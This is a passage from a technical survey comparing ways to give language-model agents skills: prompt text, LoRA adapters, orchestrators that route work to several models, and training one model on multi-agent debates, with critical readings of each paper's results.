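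LatentSkill beats a shared adapter by a much larger margin than *Parametric Skills* does, probably because demonstrations were scarce. Its shared adapter learned from the same 737 trajectories, while the one in *Parametric Skills* learned from 41,686 individual ALFWorld steps. A hypernetwork may be most useful for skills with few examples. LatentSkill's result also depends on how strongly the adapter is applied. Multiplying the update by 0.6 gave 74.3% in familiar rooms, which was the best of nine settings and matches the headline figure, while multiplying it by 1.2 gave 22.9%.

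Skill-to-LoRA solved 65 of 210 software tasks, compared with 54 with the full skill text and 59 with no skill. Zhang and Qi took the 21 skills from SWE-Skills-Bench, leaving out those that had lowered scores there. Some of the gain seems to have little to do with the particular skill. On a subset of tasks, the pass rate was 46.7% with the right adapter and 35.6% with either the least similar wrong adapter or the right skill's text. The adapters used only 6.6% fewer tokens per step than the text, probably because code and tool output filled most of the prompt.

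PEAM succeeded in 23 of 33 trials and Voyager in 18. Guo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.018, but an exact test on paired trials with a net difference of five gives at least 0.06. The reduction in tokens is clearer, since PEAM used 4,600 per task and Voyager used 31,200.

### Overwritten, or stored but not activated

An agent must retain its earlier skills as it learns new ones. In PEAM, a shared adapter lost 32.4% of its crafting performance after further training on gathering and then combat. Separate adapters for each category necessarily lost none, because training one doesn't change the others. Two crafting skills can still interfere with each other because they share an adapter.

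Zhao and colleagues instead merge the adapter from each solved task into one running average, giving the new adapter a weight of 10%. Adding a little of this average to each new adapter raised the score on single-skill tasks from 53.2 to 56.5. But older skills fade, because after 20 more merges a skill has only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of its original weight.

In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails* (October 2026), Qiu, Tang and colleagues asked whether a model that seems to have forgotten a skill has really lost it. They divided 100 skills from the TaskBench benchmark into five families and trained Qwen3-8B on one family after another. For each request, the model had to write a plan naming the skills to use, their inputs and their order. A plan counted as correct only if every part was right.

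After training on language and speech skills, the model wrote correct plans for 77.5% of those requests. Eight training steps into the next family of skills, it got none right. With GRPO, the score fell from 84.3% to zero in six steps. SKILL0 also fell to zero, although the paper gives conflicting figures for how quickly. Slower training didn't help, because at each of eight learning rates the model either forgot the old skills or had barely begun to learn the new ones.

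To find out what remained, Qiu and colleagues took a version of the model that failed all 408 old requests and added the exact names of the required skills to the prompt:

| Model and prompt | Correct plans (%) |
|---|---|
| Retrained model, request only | 0 |
| Retrained model, with the right skill names | 69.9 |
| Retrained model, with a wrong name from the same family | 6.9 |
| Retrained model, with a description but no name | 0 |
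| Untrained model, with the right skill names | 0 |
| Untrained model, with the right names and argument fields | 70.1 |

The recovery when skills were named suggests that the model retained much of what it had learned but that ordinary requests no longer activated it. Naming the skills shouldn't have helped if the later training had overwritten them. In the dashboard example, the model would ignore the time zone when asked for "September's sales" but set it correctly when the request named `export-sales-report`.

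With more training on the new family, the model began to lose the skills themselves. After 126 steps, the right names recovered 54.7% of plans with supervised fine-tuning and 37.0% with GRPO.

The test may overstate how much of each procedure survived. A correct plan has to contain the skill names, so the hint supplies part of the answer. In the last row of the table, an untrained model does just as well when given the names and argument fields. The retrained model may therefore have kept mostly knowledge of those fields and the output format.

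### Factorised skill memory

Qiu and colleagues' solution, factorised skill memory, stores the skills separately from the classifier that finds them. Each family of skills gets its own rank-16 adapter, which never changes after training. A simple text classifier learns which words are typical of requests for each family. It keeps only word statistics, so the system can discard the old requests. For a new request, the classifier picks one adapter, and the model uses it to write the plan. The model still has to choose among the 9 to 40 skills in that family.

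The system wrote correct plans for 66.0% of requests, averaged over two training orders. The best competing method that kept no old examples reached 51.6%, and a method that kept 100 examples from each earlier family reached 67.9%. The classifier chose the right adapter 93.4% of the time. Perfect choices would have raised the score to 71.8%, so most of the remaining errors came from the adapters. The five adapters together add less than 1% to the model's size.

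The five families cover different subjects, such as daily life and image processing, which makes it easier to sort requests by their wording. Accuracy fell from 98.9% or more with two families to 93.4% with five. A company with 50 similar dashboards could have the same trouble choosing an adapter as choosing a text skill.

### Text, adapters and shared weights

| | Text in the prompt | Separate adapters | Shared model weights |
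|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per use | Extra tokens in every round | No skill text, but the server must store and load the adapter | Nothing extra |
| Updating | Edit the file | Train or generate a new adapter | Train the model again and retest its other skills |
| Deletion | Delete the file | Delete the adapter | No simple method |
| Inspection | Read the file | Mostly by testing behaviour | Only by testing behaviour |
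| Transfer to another model | Copy the file | Make a new adapter | Train the other model |
| Interference | Other text can distract the model | Low when separate, but combined adapters can clash | New training can hide or overwrite old skills |

Adapters are hard to inspect even with special tools. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write out the skill document behind an adapter. It recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions from adapters made by LatentSkill's hypernetwork, but 1% to 2% from adapters that had learned only from example answers, as in Skill-to-LoRA.

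Adapters can also lose details. On 323 tasks that each required several specific behaviours from a skill, adapters trained on example answers gave only 47% to 58% of the improvement from the skill's text. Adapters did much better in the results above, perhaps because general habits are enough for many ALFWorld tasks. Zhang and Qi warn that an adapter may not retain rare cases or exact settings.

An adapter works only with the model it was made for, but any model that can follow a text skill can use it. Swadha and colleagues had an agent study an ALFWorld adapter's behaviour and describe it as a text skill, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 5.2% to 54.5%. But skills written with feedback on task success and no access to the adapter worked about as well, so the adapter may have contributed little. Keeping the original text and making a new adapter from it is easier than turning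 an adapter back into text.

Using more adapters can lower accuracy, as Su and colleagues found for skill texts. In *LatentSkill*, a model with two adapters added together solved 20 of 31 tasks, one fewer than with the better adapter alone. Adding the parts common to both skills only once raised this to 25. In ParametricSkills, joining the skill texts and making one adapter from the result scored higher (50.9) than averaging separate adapters (44.3).

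### When an adapter pays for itself

Suppose the dashboard skill has 2,078 tokens, the average Cao and colleagues found, and stays in the prompt for all ten rounds of an export. Assume that input tokens cost \$0.50 per million and that training and testing an adapter costs \$20. Ignoring the cost of storing and loading the adapter, it saves

$$10 \times 2{,}078 \times \frac{\$0.50}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$0.0104$$

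per export, so it pays for itself after about 1,925 exports. If the dashboard changes every month and the adapter needs retraining each time, the company has to run that many exports a month. Many providers charge less for text repeated from an earlier call. If they charge a tenth of the price after the first round, the break-even point rises to about 10,100 exports.

Once trained, a hypernetwork can produce each new adapter at almost no cost. If training the hypernetwork costs \$5,000 and training an adapter separately costs \$20, the hypernetwork becomes cheaper after 250 adapters. Switching to a new backbone means paying the \$5,000 again.

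Given these trade-offs, adapters suit skills that agents use often and that rarely change, and text suits the rest. PEAM uses a similar rule to choose which skills to train into weights. It gives each skill a score, which rises with how often the agent is likely to use the skill, how long its code is and how reliably it works, and falls if the skill resembles one already stored.

The saving matters only if the adapter works as well as the text. If the adapter fails on one more export in every hundred than the text does, and each failure costs the company \$1, the extra failures add \$0.01 per export and cancel nearly all of the saving.

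## Coordinating a given library across several models, or merging the agents into one

Most of the methods so far use one backbone model, whether it reads its skills, loads them as adapters or has learned them. But the best model for one step of a task may not be the best for the next. If a sales report contains a chart, a model trained on charts might extract the figures more reliably, while another model writes a better summary. A developer can coordinate several models, or try to get the benefits of several agents from a single model.

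### Building a library or coordinating one

Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) distinguish *MAESTRO* from most earlier research on skills, such as SkillX, AutoSkill and SKILL0, which is about how to represent skills, accumulate them or train them into a single model. *MAESTRO* starts with a finished library and trains a small model, the orchestrator, to decide which of several other models should use which skill.

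*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) divides an agent into a model, reusable artifacts such as skills, and a harness, the software that runs everything. In these terms, SkillX and AutoSkill improve the artifacts, and SKILL0 moves them into the model. MAESTRO trains an extra model to make a choice that a harness might otherwise make with fixed rules, and leaves the skills and the models that use them unchanged.

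Wu and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods could supply the library that MAESTRO coordinates. This makes sense for SkillX and AutoSkill, which produce libraries of text. SKILL0 takes a library as input and produces a trained model, so it could supply one of the models but not the skills.

### MAESTRO: choosing a model and a skill together

MAESTRO answers questions about images. At each step, the orchestrator can give its final answer or ask another model for help. A request for help is the triple

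$$a_t = (m_t, s_t, z_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the model, $s_t$ is the skill and $z_t$ is a query that the orchestrator writes. The reply goes into the orchestrator's context, and it can make up to four such requests.

One of the paper's examples is a question about a bar chart on health insurance. The orchestrator first has GLM-4.6V-Flash, a general model, use the perception skill to find the bars for 2010. It then has Chart-R1, a model trained on charts, use the chart skill to read the value for "Uninsured now".

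The orchestrator has 4 billion parameters. It can call five frozen models, known as experts, which have 4 to 9 billion parameters each and include specialists in science, medical images and charts.

The library has two levels. The orchestrator is given only five broad skills, for geometry, charts, counting, perception and science. The software then selects from eight detailed skills, either by keywords or by having the expert classify the question. For example, the chart skill has the expert identify the chart as bar, line or pie, then gives it instructions for that type. Because the orchestrator handles only the broad skills, it chooses among $5 \times 5 = 25$ pairs of model and skill instead of $5 \times 8 = 40$. People wrote the five broad skills in an estimated three to five hours, largely by adapting published methods.

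Several of these skills use programs that read text or detect objects in an image, and three of the five call another vision model, DeepEyes-7B, to zoom in on details. Part of the library's contribution therefore comes from an extra model.

MAESTRO trains the orchestrator with GRPO, using groups of eight attempts. The reward is

$$R = r_{\text{ans}} + r_{\text{fmt}}.$$

The first term is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is $-1$ if the attempt breaks a formatting rule, for example by naming a skill that doesn't exist. The reward doesn't indicate which model or skill was the right choice. Training used 9,200 questions and took three and a half days on four A100 GPUs.

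Across ten benchmarks, MAESTRO averaged 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for GPT-5 and 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now well behind the best models. Six of the benchmarks come from datasets that also supplied training questions, but MAESTRO's lead over GPT-5 was similar on the other four, at half a point. GPT-5 was much better at competition mathematics (61.5% versus 43.4% on MathVision). MAESTRO averaged 2.88 seconds per question, including calls to experts, slightly faster than the four other small-model methods in the speed test.

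Wu and colleagues also report that their group of small models scored 72.9% on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. This is surprising because the orchestrator was trained only on questions about images, so the result would be worth replicating.

### What the models and the skills each contribute

The paper's main argument for choosing the model and skill together is compatibility. A skill might be worth more to one model than to another, so the best pair might not consist of the best model overall and the best skill overall. Wu and colleagues define the compatibility of a pair as

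$$C = U_{\text{both}} - U_{\text{model}} - U_{\text{skill}} + U_{\text{neither}},$$

where $U$ is the expected reward with both, with the model alone, with the skill alone, or with neither. If $C$ is zero, the two gains simply add up.

Their ablation makes it possible to calculate the same quantity for the system as a whole. The table shows average accuracy over the ten benchmarks:

| | No experts (%) | Experts (%) | Gain from experts |
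|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 55.8 | 67.4 | +11.6 |
| Skills | 58.0 | 70.1 | +12.1 |
| Gain from skills | +2.2 | +2.7 | +0.5 |

The skills alone add 2.2 points and the experts alone add 11.6. Together they add 14.3, only 0.5 more than the 13.8 expected without any interaction. Wu and colleagues argue that the ablation supports compatibility because removing either part lowers the score, but the score would also fall if the skills helped every model equally.

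An average can hide larger effects on individual benchmarks, so it is worth calculating the interaction for each one. These five include the highest and lowest values:

| Benchmark | Skills alone | Experts alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | +0.4 | +5.8 | +2.8 |
| VStar (small details) | +3.0 | +4.2 | +2.3 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | +2.3 | +15.8 | 0.0 |
| Geometry3K (geometry) | +2.5 | +55.2 | −0.1 |
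| HRBench-4K (large images) | +3.4 | +4.1 | −1.4 |

The chart result is what we would expect if compatibility mattered, since the chart skill does little for the small orchestrator but seems to help when a chart specialist is available. However, the differences of 2.8 points on ChartQA (14 of 500 questions) and 2.3 points on VStar (about 4 of 191) could be due to chance. Compatibility may still matter for particular questions, but these results give little evidence that it explains much of MAESTRO's performance.

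Geometry accounts for almost half of the experts' total contribution. The orchestrator by itself scores 19.8% on geometry, so sending every geometry question to one larger model might bring most of that gain without choosing among five. A comparison with the best single expert would help settle this. Wu and colleagues include one for four additional benchmarks, where the strongest single model in the pool averaged 55.7% and MAESTRO 52.7%.

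MAESTRO moved ahead of the single model, to 59.5%, when the researchers added two models and four broad skills without retraining the orchestrator. Most of its lead came from one benchmark, in which agents write programs from diagrams. The orchestrator can evidently use some models and skills that were absent from its training. But the researchers had based the new skills on the task definitions and scoring rules of these four benchmarks, so the test was unusually favourable.

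Adding models and skills generally raises the score that perfect choices could achieve, but it also creates more ways to choose badly. Wu and colleagues point out that the orchestrator benefits only if the first effect outweighs the second. Agents with large skill libraries have the same problem.

### What the orchestrator learns

With the same experts and skills, the orchestrator averaged 52.7% before training and 70.1% afterwards. Wu and colleagues attribute the whole 17.4-point gain to better routing and cite it as evidence against choosing skills by text similarity. The results don't establish either claim, because the untrained orchestrator isn't a similarity search and often failed at something more basic than routing. On VStar, it scored 41.4% when it could call experts but 77.0% when it answered directly.

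Training with only the formatting reward raised the average to 61.3%, and with only the answer reward to 57.0%. Learning to make valid requests therefore accounts for a large part of the improvement. The orchestrator's instructions list what each model is best at, such as Chart-R1 for charts and MedGemma for medical images. A fixed rule that followed this list might do well, and comparing MAESTRO with it would show how much reinforcement learning adds to the routing itself.

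The most common failures were on questions that fit two skills, such as a chart question that also requires scientific knowledge. The orchestrator tended to choose one skill and not reconsider. At least one of 16 attempts was correct for 84.9% of questions, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of plenty of room for improvement. But with four answer choices, random guessing would succeed at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{16}$), so on multiple-choice benchmarks this result is weak evidence about routing.

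### AgentSkillOS: arranging skills in a task graph

MAESTRO usually needs one or two skills per question, but larger jobs may need several skills whose outputs depend on each other. AgentSkillOS, which Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) present in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, plans such jobs. Like MAESTRO, it assumes that people have already collected the skills, but it runs every step on the same model.

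AgentSkillOS first sorts the library into a capability tree. The top level has five fixed categories, such as data processing and content creation. A language model divides each category into smaller groups until every group is below a size limit. For a new task, the model works down the tree and picks the relevant branches. The system encourages it to include skills that could help in less obvious ways, which a search for similar wording might miss. The model then removes duplicates and keeps at most eight skills.

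Next, the model arranges the skills in a task graph, where each node is a step that uses one skill and each arrow shows that one step needs another's output. A graph for turning September's orders into a presentation might start with a node that exports the data. Two more nodes could then draw charts and write a summary in parallel, and a final node would combine them into slides. The agent receives separate instructions for each node, including which files earlier steps have produced and how later steps will use the node's output. Users can choose a graph that adds steps to improve quality, runs as much as possible in parallel, or uses as few steps as possible.

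The researchers tested libraries of 200, 1,000 and 200,000 skills. In the largest, only the 10,000 most-installed skills were eligible for the tree, and the rest went into a separate search index. There were 30 tasks, such as making a slide deck about quantum computing. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the results in pairs, judging each pair twice with the order reversed. Each system faced four others on every task, which gives 120 comparisons:

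| Wins, ties, losses | 200 skills | 1,000 skills | 200,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSkillOS, quality first | 78, 24, 18 | 67, 25, 28 | 70, 20, 30 |
| Claude Code with the full library | 34, 23, 63 | 48, 16, 56 | 35, 20, 65 |
| Claude Code without skills | 19, 28, 73 | 29, 20, 71 | 25, 24, 71 |

The paper scores these comparisons on a scale where the quality-first version gets 100 and Claude Code without skills gets 0, although the latter still won between 19 and 29 comparisons. Li and colleagues argue that Claude Code does worse as the library grows because more of the skills become invisible to it. That may be true, but its results show no steady decline.

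AgentSkillOS also beat a version of Claude Code that received the ideal skills for each task but no graph. The researchers conclude that the graph matters even when the agent has the right skills. This is plausible, but AgentSkillOS had two other advantages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its plans, while Claude Code used only the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AgentSkillOS also started the agent afresh for each node, which probably used more computation. A fairer test would have Opus write a plain list of steps for Claude Code and give both systems the same amount of computation.

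### SkillOrchestra: a handbook of agents' strengths

*SkillOrchestra* (2026) builds its own "Skill Handbook" from trajectories and uses it to route work among several models, which in its main tests range from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1-70B. This doesn't match *MAESTRO*'s description of it as a system in which a single backbone selects among skills. SkillOrchestra therefore does both jobs that *MAESTRO* treats as separate.

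It also uses the word "skill" differently. A skill in the handbook is an ability that a step requires, such as symbolic logic, listed with a description and some signs that a step needs it. The handbook uses these skills to assign the work, and they don't contain a procedure for doing it.

To build the handbook, SkillOrchestra runs the same task with different agents. When one succeeds and another fails, a language model compares the two trajectories and names the missing ability. SkillOrchestra then counts how often each agent succeeds at tasks that require it. If an agent's results on one skill vary widely, the skill may cover several abilities, and a model considers splitting it. If each agent has nearly the same success rate on two skills, keeping both doesn't help route tasks to agents, so the model considers merging them. Most libraries instead merge skills whose texts are similar.

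For each step, the orchestrator identifies the relevant skills and picks the agent $A$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_\sigma w_\sigma\,\frac{\alpha_{A,\sigma}}{\alpha_{A,\sigma} + \beta_{A,\sigma}} - \lambda\, C_A.$$

Here $w_\sigma$ is the importance of skill $\sigma$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the agent's successes and failures with it (plus small starting values), $C_A$ is the agent's cost, and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost.

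Suppose a step in the sales report requires date arithmetic. A large model has succeeded 18 times out of 20 and costs 5 cents, while a small one has succeeded 8 times out of 12 and costs 1 cent. With $\lambda = 0.02$ per cent spent, and ignoring the starting values, the large model scores $0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$ and the small one scores $0.67 - 0.02 = 0.65$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the small model scores higher, at 0.57 against 0.40. An operator can read these numbers and change $\lambda$ without retraining anything, which isn't possible with MAESTRO's orchestrator.

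On seven question-answering datasets, SkillOrchestra averaged 47.4%, compared with 41.6% for Router-R1, a router trained with reinforcement learning. Both used Qwen2.5-3B as the orchestrator and routed to the same set of models. Router-R1 sent 98% of its calls to Llama-3.1-70B, a failure the paper calls routing collapse. SkillOrchestra sent 45% to Mixtral-8x22B, 26% to Qwen2.5-7B and 15% to Llama, and its total cost was about a quarter lower. SkillOrchestra's higher figure of 51.6% is the best result among several orchestrators, so it is probably a little inflated.

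The handbook also worked with other orchestrators. On three of the datasets, a handbook built with Qwen2.5-3B as the orchestrator raised the score from 35.7% to 60.0% when Qwen2.5-7B used it. However, a strong model such as GPT-5 reviews the handbook's entries, so SkillOrchestra benefits from outside knowledge that a router trained only on rewards doesn't have.

A longer handbook isn't always better, because a weak orchestrator may confuse closely related skills. SkillOrchestra therefore tests different parts of the handbook and keeps those that suit the orchestrator. This was important in an ablation on 100 questions that required searching and coding:

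| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No handbook | 71.0 |
| Handbook without splitting, merging or selection | 79.0 |
| Handbook without selection | 79.3 |
| No fine-grained skills | 80.4 |
| Full system | 85.0 |

Splitting and merging barely changed accuracy but lowered the cost from \$5.5 to \$3.4. Selection added 5.7 points but raised the cost to \$9.3, so part of its benefit may come from using more expensive agents.

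SkillOrchestra and MAESTRO share no benchmarks, so there is no direct evidence on whether recording agents' strengths in a handbook works better than training an orchestrator to learn them.

### Li's conversion: several agents into one

Coordination adds overhead because each agent has to read the task and the others' messages. Li asked when one model with skills can replace a team of agents, and in the same paper measured how well models choose among many skills.

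The conversion breaks each agent's written instructions into separate abilities. Each ability becomes a skill, with a tool attached if it needs one. If one agent used to pass its work to another, the first skill also specifies an output that the second can use. For example, a solver and a verifier become the skills "solve" and "verify", and "solve" has to produce a solution in a form that "verify" can check.

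Li defines a perfect conversion as one in which the single agent gives every possible answer with the same probability as the team. The paper proposes that this is possible if and only if the team meets three conditions:

- **Ordered communication.** The agents' contributions can go in a sequence without losing information.
- **Shared history.** Each agent's output depends only on messages that all of them can read.
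- **The same backbone.** All the agents use the same model.

The last condition rules out MAESTRO. A prompt can tell the 4-billion-parameter orchestrator to act like Chart-R1 or MedGemma, but it can't supply what those models learned in training. In MAESTRO's ablation, the average fell from 70.1% to 58.0% when the orchestrator had the skills but not the experts, which gives some idea of the loss.

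Li says a writer and a critic who take turns can be merged into one agent, but this example breaks the ordering condition, which requires a graph without loops. Treating each turn (draft, criticism, second draft and so on) as a separate step would remove the loop if the number of rounds has a limit. But the same change would work for two debaters with a shared transcript, and Li lists debate as impossible to convert because the agents have opposing aims. None of the three conditions involves aims, so they can't be the complete test that the paper proposes.

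Even a team that meets all three conditions may not convert perfectly to a single agent. In a single call, the model has the instructions for every role in its context. When it reaches the verification step, it may check a solution less strictly if it has just written that solution under the solver's instructions.

Li tested the conversion with GPT-4o-mini on three kinds of team. A decomposer, a solver and a verifier worked on arithmetic problems from GSM8K. A coder, a critic and a refiner wrote programs for HumanEval. Four agents planned, retrieved, reasoned and combined the results for HotpotQA. Each team became a single call whose output had a labelled part for each skill:

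| Benchmark | Accuracy, team → one agent (%) | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94 → 92 | 1,407 → 616 | 10.6 → 7.5 |
| HumanEval | 100 → 100 | 1,400 → 749 | 7.2 → 3.0 |
| HotpotQA | 84 → 88 | 4,359 → 1,816 | 11.7 → 4.6 |

On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens than the team and took half as long, because the team had to send the task and earlier results to the model three or four times.

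The evidence that quality stayed the same is much weaker. The HumanEval score measures only whether the code has valid syntax, so a program that gives the wrong answer can pass. The other scores are consistent with tests of 50 questions, which would make the differences one question on GSM8K and two on HotpotQA. The results also don't include GPT-4o-mini answering with an ordinary prompt, so they don't show whether either the team or the skills were needed.

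The experiment also doesn't test the main difficulty of a skill library, which is choosing between skills, because the model used all three or four every time in a fixed order. A team of ten agents with several abilities each could produce dozens of skills, many of them similar. Li points out that the conversion saves money only while choosing a skill costs less than the messages the conversion replaces, and suggests that a team with specialised routers may be better for very large libraries.

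### Training one model on the agents' conversations

Li's conversion excludes debate, among other arrangements. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), including Li, try to obtain the benefits of debate through training instead. AgentArk has no skill library, so it moves a way of working that came from the team's exchange of messages into the model's weights.

In the main experiments, five copies of the same model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their own over several rounds. AgentArk keeps the reasoning that led to the correct answer and gives priority to cases in which an agent started with a mistake and then fixed it. It uses these transcripts to train a smaller model in three ways:

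- **Fine-tuning on reasoning.** The student learns to reproduce the reasoning and the final answer.
- **Varied solutions.** A strong model picks up to three different correct solutions for each question, and the student learns from all of them.
- **Rewards for each step.** A second model learns from the debates to score individual steps of reasoning. The student then makes its own attempts, and GRPO trains it with those scores.

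Across 120 experiments, mostly on mathematics and medical questions, training improved the student's accuracy by an average of 4.8%, leaving it slightly below the debating team. Rewarding each step gave the most consistent gains. A model judging the students' reasoning rated the student trained this way much higher for checking its work along the way (4.07, compared with 2.41 before training).

The benefit averaged 4% to 6% when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, and 1% to 3% when they didn't. Increasing the number of debaters from 5 to 20 helped the Qwen3-8B student a little, but it didn't help the Qwen3-0.6B student and sometimes made it worse. Luo and colleagues suggest that the smallest model couldn't absorb such long and varied reasoning.

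It is hard to tell how much the debate itself contributed. In the main comparison, the debaters were copies of Qwen3-32B, and the students were much smaller models. A student usually improves when it learns from a stronger teacher's correct solutions, even without debate. Researchers could isolate the effect of debate by training one student on solutions from debates and another on the same number of correct solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote by itself. Luo and colleagues do compare AgentArk with a student that learned from its own attempts. That student gained 0.99% on GSM8K and AgentArk's gained 1.62%, but the two differed both in their teacher and in whether they learned from debates.

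AgentArk covers only reasoning and leaves tools for later work, so it doesn't show whether one model could learn to do the work of agents that operate a dashboard. OPPO Research Institute's *Chain-of-Agents* (2025) is closer to that case. It takes successful runs by a team of agents that plan, call tools and review their results, and rewrites each run as the trajectory of one model that takes on these roles in turn. It then fine-tunes a model on these trajectories and trains it further with reinforcement learning on difficult tasks with checkable answers.
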